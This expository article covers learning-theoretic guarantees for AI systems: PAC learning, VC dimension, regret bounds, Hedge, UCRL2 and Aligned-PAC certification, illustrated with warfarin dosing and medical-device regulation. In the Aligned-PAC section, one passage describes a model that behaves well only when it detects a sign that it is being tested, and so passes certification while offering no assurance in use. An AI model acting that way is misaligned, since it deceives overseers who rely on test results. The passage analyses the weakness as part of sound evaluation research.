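# AI systems as learning algorithms: PAC guarantees, regret bounds and deployed models

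## Two things that "the AI system" can mean

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs work out rules from examples or experience instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data a learning procedure needs, how many mistakes it makes along the way, and when it fails no matter how long it runs. Some researchers hope to use theorems from learning theory as part of the argument that an AI system is safe. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy argues that a mathematical theory of agents would let people prove, within a model, that a given AI design is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues the goals its makers intended. People would then still need to become confident in the model's assumptions.

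To prove something about an AI system, one must first say which of two mathematical objects it is. A *trained model* is the fixed function from inputs to outputs that remains when training stops. A *learner* is a procedure that turns data or past experience into behaviour, and keeps updating that behaviour as more arrives. Most theorems in learning theory are about learners, but most AI products are closer to trained models. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes the usual practice in reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and reward, as "train-then-fix": engineers train a system, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has dropped.

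### A dosing formula and a dosing procedure

Researchers have built both kinds of object for the same medical problem, choosing a patient's first dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke, and too much can cause internal bleeding. Bastani and Bayati explain in *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates* that doctors commonly start everyone on 5 mg a day and adjust the dose over a few weeks of blood tests.

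The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium evaluated a trained model in *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009). It fitted a formula to the records of 4,043 patients, using clinical facts and genetic markers, then tested it on 1,009 others. Of the test patients who needed a low dose (21 mg a week or less), the formula identified 49.4%, compared with 33.3% for a version without the genetic markers. Let X be the set of possible patient records and Y the set of doses. The formula is a function f from X to Y, and it stays the same from one patient to the next. A large neural network differs only in scale, and its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, correspond to the formula's coefficients. If a model picks its output at random, as chatbots usually do, f(x) is a probability distribution over outputs. The US Food and Drug Administration's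 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls a fixed function of this kind a "locked" algorithm, defined as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input.

The method the consortium used to get its formula is a different object, A. It takes a dataset S, a list of patient records with the dose that eventually suited each patient, and returns a function, A(S) = f. A returns a different formula if it is given another country's records, and a revised one if last month's patients are added to S. A must include every choice that affects the result, because the data alone do not determine it. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that infinitely many functions can match a training set and still differ on inputs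 outside it. Which of them training produces depends on the optimiser, the network's architecture, the order of the data and other factors.

Bastani and Bayati built a more active learner, the LASSO Bandit. Patients arrive one at a time. For each patient, the program receives 93 facts, chooses a low, medium or high dose, and is then told only whether that choice was right. Giving a patient the medium dose provides no evidence about what the high dose would have done, so to gather data the program must sometimes try a dose that does not look best. The program's choices determine what data it gets, so there is no dataset in advance. A learner of this kind is a map from everything that has happened so far to the next action. Bastani and Bayati tested theirs in simulation, on the stored records of 5,528 patients whose correct dose was already known.

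### Environments, histories and what the learner takes to be possible

The standard vocabulary for learners that act comes from reinforcement learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) states it in its most general form. The *environment* is whatever receives the actions and returns observations and rewards; here it is the hospital and its patients. A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Formally, an environment takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each possible next observation. A *policy* takes a history and gives a probability for each possible action. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened. Bastani and Bayati set it to 0 for a correct dose and −1 for a wrong one, so the total reward is minus the number of wrong doses. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps over which someone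 judges the behaviour, say 5,000 patients.

Whole histories are unwieldy, and much of the theory uses a simpler environment, the *Markov decision process* or MDP. An MDP has states, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a program adjusts one patient's dose over the first four weeks. The state might be the latest blood test and the last few doses, the action is tomorrow's dose, and the reward records whether the blood test stays in the target range. This is an MDP if nothing earlier in the patient's history helps to predict tomorrow's test once the state is known. An MDP has a best policy that depends only on the current state, so a learner that has found it can stop learning. Behdin and colleagues object that the usual MDP assumptions, such as unchanging dynamics and being able to return to earlier states, rarely hold for systems in use. In the history formalism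 no situation ever recurs exactly, so a hospital that has given a patient the wrong dose cannot return to the situation before it.

A learner also needs a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules or environments that it treats as possible. Bastani and Bayati assume that the expected reward of each dose is a weighted sum of the facts about the patient, so each choice of weights is one hypothesis. A problem is *realizable* if the truth belongs to the class and *nonrealizable* otherwise. The dosing problem looks nonrealizable, because a weighted sum can take any value but the reward is always 0 or −1. Bastani and Bayati acknowledge the mismatch and say that their technical assumptions may not hold on the real records. Their program still performed well on those records, but this is an experimental finding that their theorem may not cover. Kosoy expects realistic agents to normally face nonrealizable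 problems, because an agent must be able to compute with its hypotheses and the real world may require too much computation.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs seen in training and those met in use. Warfarin dosing provides an example with real patients. In *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*, Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 1,015 people to a fixed dosing algorithm with genetic data or to one without, and measured how much of the first month each patient's blood test spent in the target range. The overall averages were nearly equal, at 45.2% with genetic data and 45.4% without. Among Black patients the genetic algorithm did worse, 35.2% against 43.5%. Among the others it did slightly better, 48.8% against 46.1%, but that gap could be due to chance. Kimmel and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the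 groups might also be due to chance, though they had predicted it and planned the comparison beforehand. A later review, *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics*, identifies a likely cause: the algorithm took no account of genetic variants specific to African populations. The review also notes that genetic dosing showed a significant benefit in a subsequent trial, where 6% of the patients were Black instead of 27%. The trials may have differed in other ways too, but if a fixed formula helps one group and harms another, its average performance depends on the mix of patients.

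Behdin and colleagues list further ways the world can come to differ from the training data. A system's own actions can change the situations it encounters next, conditions can change for outside reasons (such as a new drug that interacts with warfarin), the people in charge can change what they want, and some situations are simply new.

### A learner is a fixed function too

A learner is a fixed function, just as a trained model is, if its input is the whole history. The LASSO Bandit is a computer program with a fixed starting state, so the same history always produces the same dose, or the same probabilities over doses. That function is set before the first patient arrives. Abel and colleagues define an agent this way and say that they see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. Whether the LASSO Bandit meets the FDA's test for a locked algorithm depends on what counts as the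 input. It is locked if the input is the full history, but not if the input is one patient's record, because the tenth and the four-thousandth patients may get different doses even if their records are identical.

To recover the idea of learning, Abel and colleagues pick a set of simple policies, called a *basis*, and describe the agent as switching among them. A *learning rule* σ selects a member of the basis for each history h, and the agent λ does what that member would do at h, so λ(h) = σ(h)(h). For a neural network, each setting of the weights is a member of the basis, and the learning rule is gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step. The agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it always agrees with a single member of the basis. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses nearly the same construction, but allows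 the learning rule to choose its policy at random.

The answer depends on the basis, however. Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent whatever there are infinitely many bases among which it can be described as switching. Take the doctors' rule, always a medium dose, and a basis of two odd policies: one gives medium doses to odd-numbered patients and low doses to even-numbered ones, and the other does the reverse. Relative to that basis, the doctors' rule switches at every patient and never settles, so it counts as learning for ever. Nobody would choose this basis. For the systems discussed here the natural one is the set of functions from the current input to an output, one for each setting of the weights, and a trained model then stays on one member for good. (A frozen language model can still adapt to information inside a long input, which complicates the picture.)

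### Two claims that can come apart

Both objects are functions, so the useful distinction is between the kinds of theorem proved about them. A theorem about a trained model fixes one set of weights and describes how that function behaves on some population of inputs. A theorem about a learner covers all the datasets or environments in a class and describes how the procedure performs in each, without describing any particular set of weights. Kosoy asks for a guarantee that holds in every environment in the class, under stated assumptions, rather than just good average results over many possible worlds, because people only ever observe one world.

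The theorems also differ in whether they still apply after the model is updated. If engineers retrain a model on data from new patients, a theorem about the old weights doesn't cover the new ones. A theorem about a learner already accounts for updates, and its guarantee can fail if engineers stop them.

Guarantees for learners come in two main forms. Under a *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct"), there is a high probability over the training data that the rule the learner returns will rarely err on new cases from the same source. A *regret guarantee* limits how much worse the learner does in total over the whole horizon than a stated *comparator*, such as the best policy in a set or a human doctor.

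A supplier might tell a hospital that "this model errs on at most 1% of such patients" or that "this procedure will come to err rarely in any hospital of this kind". (The 1% is illustrative; real warfarin dosing has a much higher error rate.) The first claim can be true even if the second is false. For example, a procedure that uses only the genetic variants that matter for one hospital's patients may produce a formula that passes a large test on those patients. In a hospital where other variants matter, the same procedure may never reach a low error rate, however many records it receives, because its hypothesis class contains no good rule for that hospital.

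The second claim can also be true while the first is false, as Bastani and Bayati's simulation shows. They prove a regret bound for the LASSO Bandit, under which its total shortfall grows very slowly with the number of patients. Yet for roughly the first 200 patients it chose worse doses, on average, than the doctors' fixed rule, which is right for 54% of people. After that it pulled ahead, and based on the shares they report, about 65% of its doses were correct after 5,000 patients. If the program were frozen after patient 100, the trained model would be worse than the rule it was meant to replace, but the bound would still hold for the learning procedure. Other learners with proven bounds were slower. One needed more than 1,500 patients to overtake the doctors, and two were still behind them at the end of the data.

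The LASSO Bandit also gave about 0.7% of patients a dose two categories off (low when they needed high, or the reverse), an error the doctors' rule never makes. Its reward was the same for every wrong dose, so a regret bound based on that reward doesn't distinguish these dangerous errors from doses only one category off.

Regulators have had to decide whether to authorise only the version of a system that they examined or an algorithm that goes on learning. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019) calls this the "update problem". So far regulators have mostly chosen the fixed version. More than 1,500 machine-learning devices had FDA clearance or authorisation by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, and in general they stay locked afterwards. China's regulator does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation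 perspectives*. The FDA now also offers an intermediate option. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit planned modifications in advance, with the methods for validating them and an assessment of their impact. The agency is then partly reviewing a procedure for changing the device, though one that permits only tightly limited changes.

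Many systems outside medicine also fall between the two definitions. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* distinguishes software that updates its parameters almost in real time from software whose makers retrain it in batches and release each new version under controls. In the batch case, each release is a trained model, and the sequence of releases is the output of a learner whose update step includes the engineers and their tests. The interval between releases can be months, as with most large language models, or much less. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers release a new model and collect user data for the next one every hour and a half to two hours, so a theorem about one set of weights would apply to the tool for about that long.

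## What a PAC guarantee says

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the definition behind PAC guarantees in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He asked how a machine could learn a skill, such as recognising tables, that nobody had programmed into it.

The usual modern definition covers rules that answer yes or no. H is the hypothesis class, and one unknown rule f in H gives the right answer for every input. Inputs come from a probability distribution D, which is also unknown. The error of a rule h is the probability that h and f disagree on a new input from D. A learner is a *PAC learner* for H if, for each ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a number m such that:

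*for every distribution D and every f in H, if the learner receives m independent examples from D with their right answers, then with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a rule with error at most ε.*

The smallest m that works is the sample complexity.

The number m comes before D and f in the guarantee, so a user can calculate it without knowing anything about the inputs, and the guarantee holds even for the D and f that are hardest to learn. This means m must be large enough for that worst case, although far fewer examples may be enough in easier cases.

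The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the examples. A hospital's first thousand patients might happen to be nearly all over 80, and δ limits how often an unrepresentative sample like this leads to a rule with too high an error. Once the examples are drawn, the learner returns one particular rule, and its error is either below ε or not. The hospital can't tell which from the definition, but it can find out more by testing the rule on new patients.

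D also has two roles. It is the source of the training examples and of the new inputs on which the rule's error counts.

Valiant's own version was stricter in some ways. It used a single parameter for both ε and δ, allowed the learned rule to make false negatives but no false positives, and required the learner to run in feasible time. Later authors separated these requirements.

### Why 7,600 examples can be enough for 2^100 rules

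Suppose that H is finite and that the learner returns any rule that agrees with all m examples. At least one such rule exists, because f is in H. Call a rule bad if its error is more than ε. A given bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

There are at most |H| bad rules. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. So the probability that any bad rule agrees with all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

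m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

About 10^30 rules (2^100) can be written in 100 bits. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives (69.3 + 6.9)/0.01, or about 7,600 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only 69 examples, and cutting δ from one in a thousand to one in a million adds about 690. Improving accuracy requires many more, since halving ε doubles the total.

### When no rule in the class is right

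The derivation assumes that f is in H. *Agnostic* PAC learning drops this assumption, so the labels can follow any pattern or be partly random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error only has to be at most ε above the lowest error of any h in H.

For a finite class, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors achieves this with 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples. In the 2^100 case that is about 1.5 million, some 200 times as many as before. The learner needs more examples because a single mistake no longer eliminates a rule. It has to distinguish a rule that errs 30% of the time from one that errs 31%, and random variation hides a difference that small until the sample is very large.

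The agnostic guarantee is also weaker because it only limits how much worse the learner does than the best rule in the class. If the best dosing formula in a class gives the wrong dose to a third of patients, a learner that gives the wrong dose to 34% meets the guarantee at ε = 0.01.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Many useful classes are infinite, so a bound that depends on ln|H| doesn't help with them. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues use the example of learning what "medium build" means for men. The true rule is a range of weights and a range of heights, which together form a rectangle on a graph of weight against height. The learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the examples of medium build, so its rectangle always lies inside the true one.

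The error bound uses four strips, one along each inside edge of the true rectangle, each just wide enough that a random man falls in it with probability ε/4. If the sample has a man in every strip, the learner's rectangle has error less than ε. With m examples, the probability that some strip is empty is at most 4(1 − ε/4)^m, so (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough to keep it to at most δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 that is about 3,300 examples, even though there are infinitely many possible rectangles.

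The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the general replacement for ln|H|. A class *shatters* a set of points if its rules can produce every pattern of yes and no on them. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 2 for intervals on a line, because an interval cannot contain two points and leave out one between them. It is 4 for rectangles, and at most log₂|H| for a finite class.

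Blumer and colleagues proved that a class has a PAC learner exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. If a class shatters a set of 2m points, it allows every combination of answers on them, so a learner that has seen the answers on m of the points can only guess the rest. If d is infinite, such a set exists for every m, so no number of examples is enough.

Their general bound is looser than the direct argument and gives about 33,000 examples for the rectangles. Later work found the best possible rates. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives them, up to constant factors, as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε when some rule in the class is perfect and (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case. It proves that the agnostic rate also holds for classes whose rules leave some inputs undefined.

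The constants can be enormous. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) showed that a very simple learner reaches the best rate when some rule is perfect. The learner splits the examples into three parts, finds a rule that fits each part, and takes a majority vote. The proof has a constant of 10 million, so for d = 100, with ε and δ as before, the bound requires over 100 billion examples. With much smaller samples it is *vacuous*, meaning that it only limits the error to some figure above 100%. The elementary formula has a worse rate but needed only 7,600 examples for a class whose VC dimension is at most 100.

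### What the guarantee leaves out

An error of 1% is an average over D, and the mistakes can fall anywhere. If one patient in 100,000 has a rare condition, a rule can be wrong about every such patient and still have an error of only 0.001%. To be sure from the overall error alone that the rule is right for 99% of these patients, a hospital would need ε = 0.0000001. With 2^100 rules, that takes about 760 million examples. If the hospital could sample patients with the condition directly, it would need only about 7,600 examples.

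The guarantee also applies only to examples drawn from D. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. One rule that fits the photos always identifies the animal correctly, while another is right when the pixel is red and wrong when it is yellow. Both rules have the same error on D, where the pixel is always red. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, but PAC theory cannot explain why it doesn't, because the derivation treats all rules that fit the examples alike.

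Aaronson and colleagues also calculate how many more examples a learner needs when the distribution changes between training and use. If inputs that matter in use were ten times rarer in training, the learner needs roughly ten times as many examples. If they never occurred in training, as with the yellow pixel, this bound provides no guarantee.

Their main theorem avoids this problem for rules that depend on only k of the input's n features. Given enough examples, any such rule that fits them keeps its low error on a new distribution if the two distributions match on every feature that either the true rule or the learned rule uses. They can differ in any way on the rest. Finding out which features matter takes about (k log n)/ε extra examples. The theorem doesn't cover the rule that flips with the pixel, because that rule uses the pixel. To apply the theorem, someone must know which features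 the trained model uses, which is easy to find out for a dosing formula but hard for a large network.

Sample complexity doesn't include computing time either. Checking 2^100 rules one by one, at a billion a second, would take about 40 trillion years. Valiant argued from cryptography that for some classes there is probably no fast method. In an encryption scheme, each secret key gives a function from messages to coded messages. With 128-bit keys there are 2^128 such functions. By the formula, about 9,600 examples contain enough information to find one with an error of at most 1%, but no feasible computation can do so if the scheme is secure.

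Finally, the definition takes the measure of error as given, and engineers may have chosen one that doesn't match what they want. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate people. Its loss depends on how much probability it assigned to what the human driver did. Model A predicts slightly better than model B where people drive within a wide lane, but in a rare emergency it assigns a 50% probability to hitting the obstacle. Because wide lanes are much more common than emergencies, A can have the lower loss, and more examples would only confirm that it does.

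### PAC definitions for what people want

Two papers from 2026 extend the PAC definition to this problem. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) represents what people want as an unknown function that marks each answer to a prompt as good or bad. An existing model produces a list of candidate answers, and the learner must pick a good one. It trains on lists in which someone has marked the good answers.

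They prove that this is possible exactly when the class of candidate marking functions has a finite "alignment dimension". This dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension, is the largest number of pairs of answers for which the class can mark either answer in each pair as good and the other as bad, in every combination. The theorem assumes that the true function is in the class and that the existing model has at least a fixed chance of giving a good answer to almost every prompt. If that chance is 10%, a list of about 46 candidates will contain a good one 99% of the time. The theorem does not cover whether the marks reflect what people really want.

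In *Aligned-PAC learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace the single measure of error with many separate requirements that together describe the intended behaviour. They call each requirement a *proxy* and define it as a triple (ℓ, D, τ), where ℓ is a loss function, D is a distribution of examples, and τ is the highest acceptable average loss. For a car, one proxy could limit imitation loss on ordinary roads, and another could limit the collision rate in emergencies.

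The proxies come from a distribution, 𝒯. The aim is to find a model h that minimises the probability that its average loss on a random proxy exceeds the threshold τ. A model gains nothing by reducing its loss further once it is below the threshold, so better lane-keeping cannot make up for collisions. Engineers can also give emergencies as much weight as they like, regardless of how rare emergencies are on the road.

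The learner now samples at two levels, seeing n proxies and m examples in total. The number of examples it needs is still called the sample complexity, and the number of proxies it needs is called the *proxy complexity*.

Most of the paper's theorems are about testing a finished model. In the simplest, a tester draws fresh proxies from 𝒯, measures the model's loss on fresh examples from each, and certifies the model only if the measured loss is within the threshold on every proxy. All losses and thresholds must lie between 0 and 1, and nobody may use the results to choose or adjust the model. With 1,382 proxies and 139 examples from each, a model whose true loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.05 on over 1% of proxies will pass with probability at most 0.001, though a good model can still fail by chance.

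Other theorems concern the "mis-alignment gap", the difference between a model's average squared violation on all of 𝒯 and on the proxies it trained on. Estimating this gap to within ε takes more data. A simple method needs about 660,000 fresh proxies at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. Its total number of examples grows as 1/ε³. A more elaborate method reduces this to 1/ε², and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. With the constants in their proof, though, the elaborate method needs more examples than the simple one at ε = 0.01.

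The remaining theorem is about a training algorithm, *proxy-boosting*, which starts with equal weights on the n training proxies and trains a model to minimise the weighted average loss. It then tests that model on fresh examples, raises the weights of the proxies on which the model did badly, and trains another. At the end it returns all the models, one of which is to be picked at random for each use. If the models kept violating a proxy, its weight would grow so large that the next model would have to do well on it.

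The proof assumes that some model in H satisfies almost every proxy in 𝒯 with a margin, and that each round of training comes close to the best possible weighted average, whatever the weights. Both assumptions are strong. If the margin exceeds the shortfall from that best average by 0.1, about 44,000 rounds, each training one model, are enough for 1,000 proxies. The resulting collection of models meets every training proxy on average, although some models may violate a few proxies badly.

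### From the requirements tested to the rest

Proxy-boosting has no guarantee for proxies outside the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many proxies a learner must see before it will satisfy the others, except in simple cases such as finite classes. For a finite class, the earlier derivation applies, with proxies in place of examples. If engineers could measure average losses exactly, a learner choosing among 2^100 possible models would need about 7,600 proxies. By the same formula, a network with a billion 16-bit weights would need over a trillion, far more than anyone is likely to write.

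The case for a trained model therefore depends on the certificate, and the amount of testing it requires is the same whatever the size of H. The certificate assumes that the proxies in the test and the requirements that matter in use come from the same 𝒯. This is the PAC assumption of a single D, applied to requirements instead of inputs, and it has the same weaknesses.

The certificate allows violations on 1% of proxies, and these could include the most important ones. A proxy with a probability of 0.1% has about a one in four chance of never coming up in 1,382 draws. Engineers can give a vital requirement more weight or always test it separately, but only if they have thought of it.

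A sign that the model is under test can play the same role as the red pixel. If every example distribution contains such a sign, a model that behaves well only when it detects the sign will satisfy both the training proxies and the fresh ones. The certificate will be correct about 𝒯, but it gives no assurance that the model will behave well in use, where the sign may be absent.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on where 𝒯 comes from. If 𝒯 is a list of a few hundred requirements, engineers can test them all, and sampling adds nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write proxies from a description of the intended behaviour. If the agent stays fixed and writes each proxy independently, the certificate covers whatever that agent would tend to write. They acknowledge that the proxies could include many near-duplicates and miss important aspects of the behaviour, and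 that the agent might share blind spots with the model it is testing. An agent that studied the model's failures before writing new proxies might find more of the missing requirements, but those proxies would no longer be independent draws from a fixed 𝒯, so the theorems would not apply.

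## What a regret guarantee says

Unlike a PAC guarantee, a regret guarantee can hold without a fixed distribution D. Orabona (2019) introduces the idea in *Online Learning* with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared difference. The adversary can pick numbers to make the learner fail, so there may be no pattern to discover. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the fixed guess that, in hindsight, would have done best on the same numbers.

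In general, the learner makes a choice x_t in each round t from 1 to T, and then pays a loss ℓ_t(x_t). For any fixed choice u,

Regret_T(u) = [ℓ_1(x_1) + … + ℓ_T(x_T)] − [ℓ_1(u) + … + ℓ_T(u)].

Here u is the comparator. A learner is *no-regret* if, for every fixed u and every sequence of losses the adversary is allowed to choose, its regret divided by T tends to zero or below. Regret can be negative because the learner can change its choice between rounds while u stays fixed.

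In the guessing game, a learner that always guesses the average of the past numbers has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, or about 41 after 10,000 rounds. This bound holds even if later numbers are nothing like earlier ones. The best fixed guess in hindsight is the average of the numbers so far, and round t can move that average by at most 1/t, so the old average is soon almost as good as the new one.

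### The Hedge algorithm

Suppose a hospital has 16 dosing formulas and 10,000 patients to treat. For each patient, a program chooses one formula and gives the dose it recommends. Before treating the next patient, the hospital learns the right dose and gives each of the 16 formulas a loss of 0 if it recommended that dose and 1 if it didn't. Learning theorists call the formulas *experts*, and compare the program's total loss with that of the expert whose total is lowest after all 10,000 patients.

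The program has to choose at random. If it were predictable, an adversary could make the chosen expert wrong and the others right in every round. With two experts, the program would be wrong T times in T rounds, while the better expert would be wrong at most T/2 times, as Orabona points out. Randomness helps only if the adversary must fix the losses before the program draws.

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, named their solution Hedge. It works as follows with N experts:

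1. Give each expert a weight of 1/N.
2. Choose an expert at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. Observe the loss of every expert, a number between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss), then go back to step 2 for the next round.

The number η, the learning rate, sets how fast an expert loses weight. The proof tracks the total weight, W, which starts at 1.

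Let p be the program's expected loss in one round, which is the average of the experts' losses weighted by their probabilities. *Hoeffding's lemma*, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, implies that the round multiplies W by at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). If L is the program's total expected loss, then after T rounds

W ≤ e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

W is also at least as large as the weight of any single expert. An expert with total loss L_i ends with weight e^(−ηL_i)/N, so

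e^(−ηL_i)/N ≤ e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L_i ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large, because the program is slow to abandon bad experts. A large η makes the second term large, because the program overreacts to single rounds. The best choice is η = √(8 ln N / T), and the regret is then at most

√(T ln N / 2).

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets this derivation as an exercise. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) works through the same steps for forecasters that are active only some of the time.

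With 16 formulas and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.047, so a formula loses about 4.6% of its weight for each wrong dose. The regret is at most about 118, or 0.012 a round. With a million formulas, the bound would be only 263, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of formulas. Freund and Schapire's original bound, √(2T ln N) + ln N, gives 238 for 16 formulas. They also show that the bound is smaller when η is set using advance knowledge that some formula will do well. If the best formula will be wrong at most 100 times, a suitable η limits the regret to about 26.

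The best η depends on T, which the hospital may not know. It can restart Hedge whenever the number of rounds doubles, but this raises the bound for 10,000 rounds to about 402. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves that gradually shrinking η gives a tighter bound of √(T ln N), or about 167.

### How the losses can be spread

The bound limits only the total excess loss, which can be concentrated in a few rounds. An excess loss of 1 in each of 118 rounds, with no excess in the other 9,882, would satisfy it. Hedge can come close to this pattern. If one formula is always right and the other 15 are always wrong, Hedge gives about 59 wrong doses on average, 58 of them to the first 120 patients. Almost half of those early patients get a wrong dose, compared with 0.6% of all 10,000 patients.

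The requirement that losses lie between 0 and 1 also matters if some errors are far worse than others. Suppose a death counts as 1 and an ordinary wrong dose as 0.001. The bound is still 118, so it allows up to 118 more deaths, on average, than the best formula would have caused. It places no useful limit on ordinary wrong doses, because even 10,000 of them add up to a loss of only 10.

If the hospital knows in advance how bad each formula's errors can be, a modified algorithm in Orabona's book can give a lower regret bound against the safer formulas. Suppose one cautious formula never causes a death, so its loss is never above 0.001, but any of the other 15 might cause one. The algorithm starts with 99.9% of the probability on the cautious formula. Over 10,000 patients, its regret against that formula is at most about 0.7, instead of 118, but its bound against the best of the risky formulas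 rises to about 705. If one of the risky formulas turned out to be excellent and never caused a death, the algorithm might take longer to switch to it.

### Environments with states

Hedge uses the loss of every expert, including those it did not choose. Bastani and Bayati's dosing program received feedback only on whether its own choice was right. When a learner sees only the result of its own action, the best possible worst-case regret over T rounds with B actions is of order √(BT). Regret then grows with the square root of the number of actions, instead of the square root of its logarithm as it does for Hedge.

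In a Markov decision process, an action can also reduce later rewards, because it affects which state comes next. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) compares the learner with the policy that has the highest long-run average reward, ρ*. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret after T steps is Tρ* minus the total reward the learner collected.

Their algorithm, UCRL2, follows a principle called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. It runs in episodes:

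1. From all the data so far, estimate the average reward of each action in each state, and the probability of each next state.
2. Form the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given those estimates. With high probability the true MDP is among them.
3. Find the plausible MDP in which some policy could earn the most, and follow that policy (or one very close to it).
4. End the episode when the learner has taken the policy's action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then return to step 1.

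If the true MDP is in the set, the optimal reward in the optimistic MDP is at least about as high as the optimal reward in the true MDP. If the policy earns that much in the true MDP, there is no regret. If it earns less, the learner gains data about the states and actions where its estimates were too optimistic, and the set of plausible MDPs shrinks.

This is close to the opposite of caution. UCRL2 may try an action because, given the data so far, the action could be excellent, even if it could also be terrible.

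Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

S is the number of states, and A is the number of actions in each state. D is the *diameter*, the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest. It appears in the bound because a bad action can take the learner to a part of the MDP with low rewards, and getting back can take up to D steps on average.

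The average regret per step goes to zero as T grows, but this can take a very long time. With 20 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 30 and δ = 0.001, the bound exceeds T, the most reward anyone could collect, for about the first 135 billion steps, so it is vacuous until then. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm there is an MDP of this size in which its expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), or about 1,160 after a million steps. UCRL2's true worst case could be anywhere between this lower bound and the upper bound. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) presents a later algorithm with regret of order √(DSAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound's growth rate.

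These results require errors to be recoverable. If one state is the patient's death, no policy leads back from it, so D is infinite and the bound places no limit on regret. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises this problem for tasks in which an agent must reach a goal. It replaces D with the longest average time to the goal from any state, under the best policy. The agent then no longer needs a route between every pair of states, but it still needs a route to the goal from wherever it ends up. Other theorems assume *resets*, in which the environment returns to a starting state after a fixed number of steps, whatever the learner did.

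Hedge has no states, but its guarantee has a related limitation. Hedge scores each expert on the rounds that actually occurred, which may differ from those that would have occurred if the program had followed that expert from the start. If an early mistake makes every later round worse for all 16 formulas, the resulting losses do not count as regret, because the best formula suffers them too.

### Posterior sampling and Bayesian regret

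The UCRL2 bound is a *worst-case* guarantee because it applies to every MDP with the stated S, A and D. *Bayesian regret* is the average regret over a *prior*, a probability distribution over the environments the learner might be in.

*Posterior sampling* is a learning method that starts from such a prior. At the start of each episode, the learner updates the prior on all the data so far, which gives the *posterior* distribution. It draws one MDP at random from the posterior, computes the best policy for that MDP and follows it until the episode ends. Early on, the draws vary widely, so the learner tries many policies. As data accumulate, the draws become more alike, and the learner changes its policy less.

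The analysis assumes that the true MDP was drawn from the prior. At the start of every episode, the sampled MDP and the true one then have the same probability distribution given the data, so the best achievable reward is, on average, the same in both. Regret therefore arises only if the chosen policy earns less in the true MDP than it would have earned in the sampled one, and this difference shrinks with more data. If the environment resets every τ steps, the argument gives a Bayesian regret bound of order τ · S · √(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

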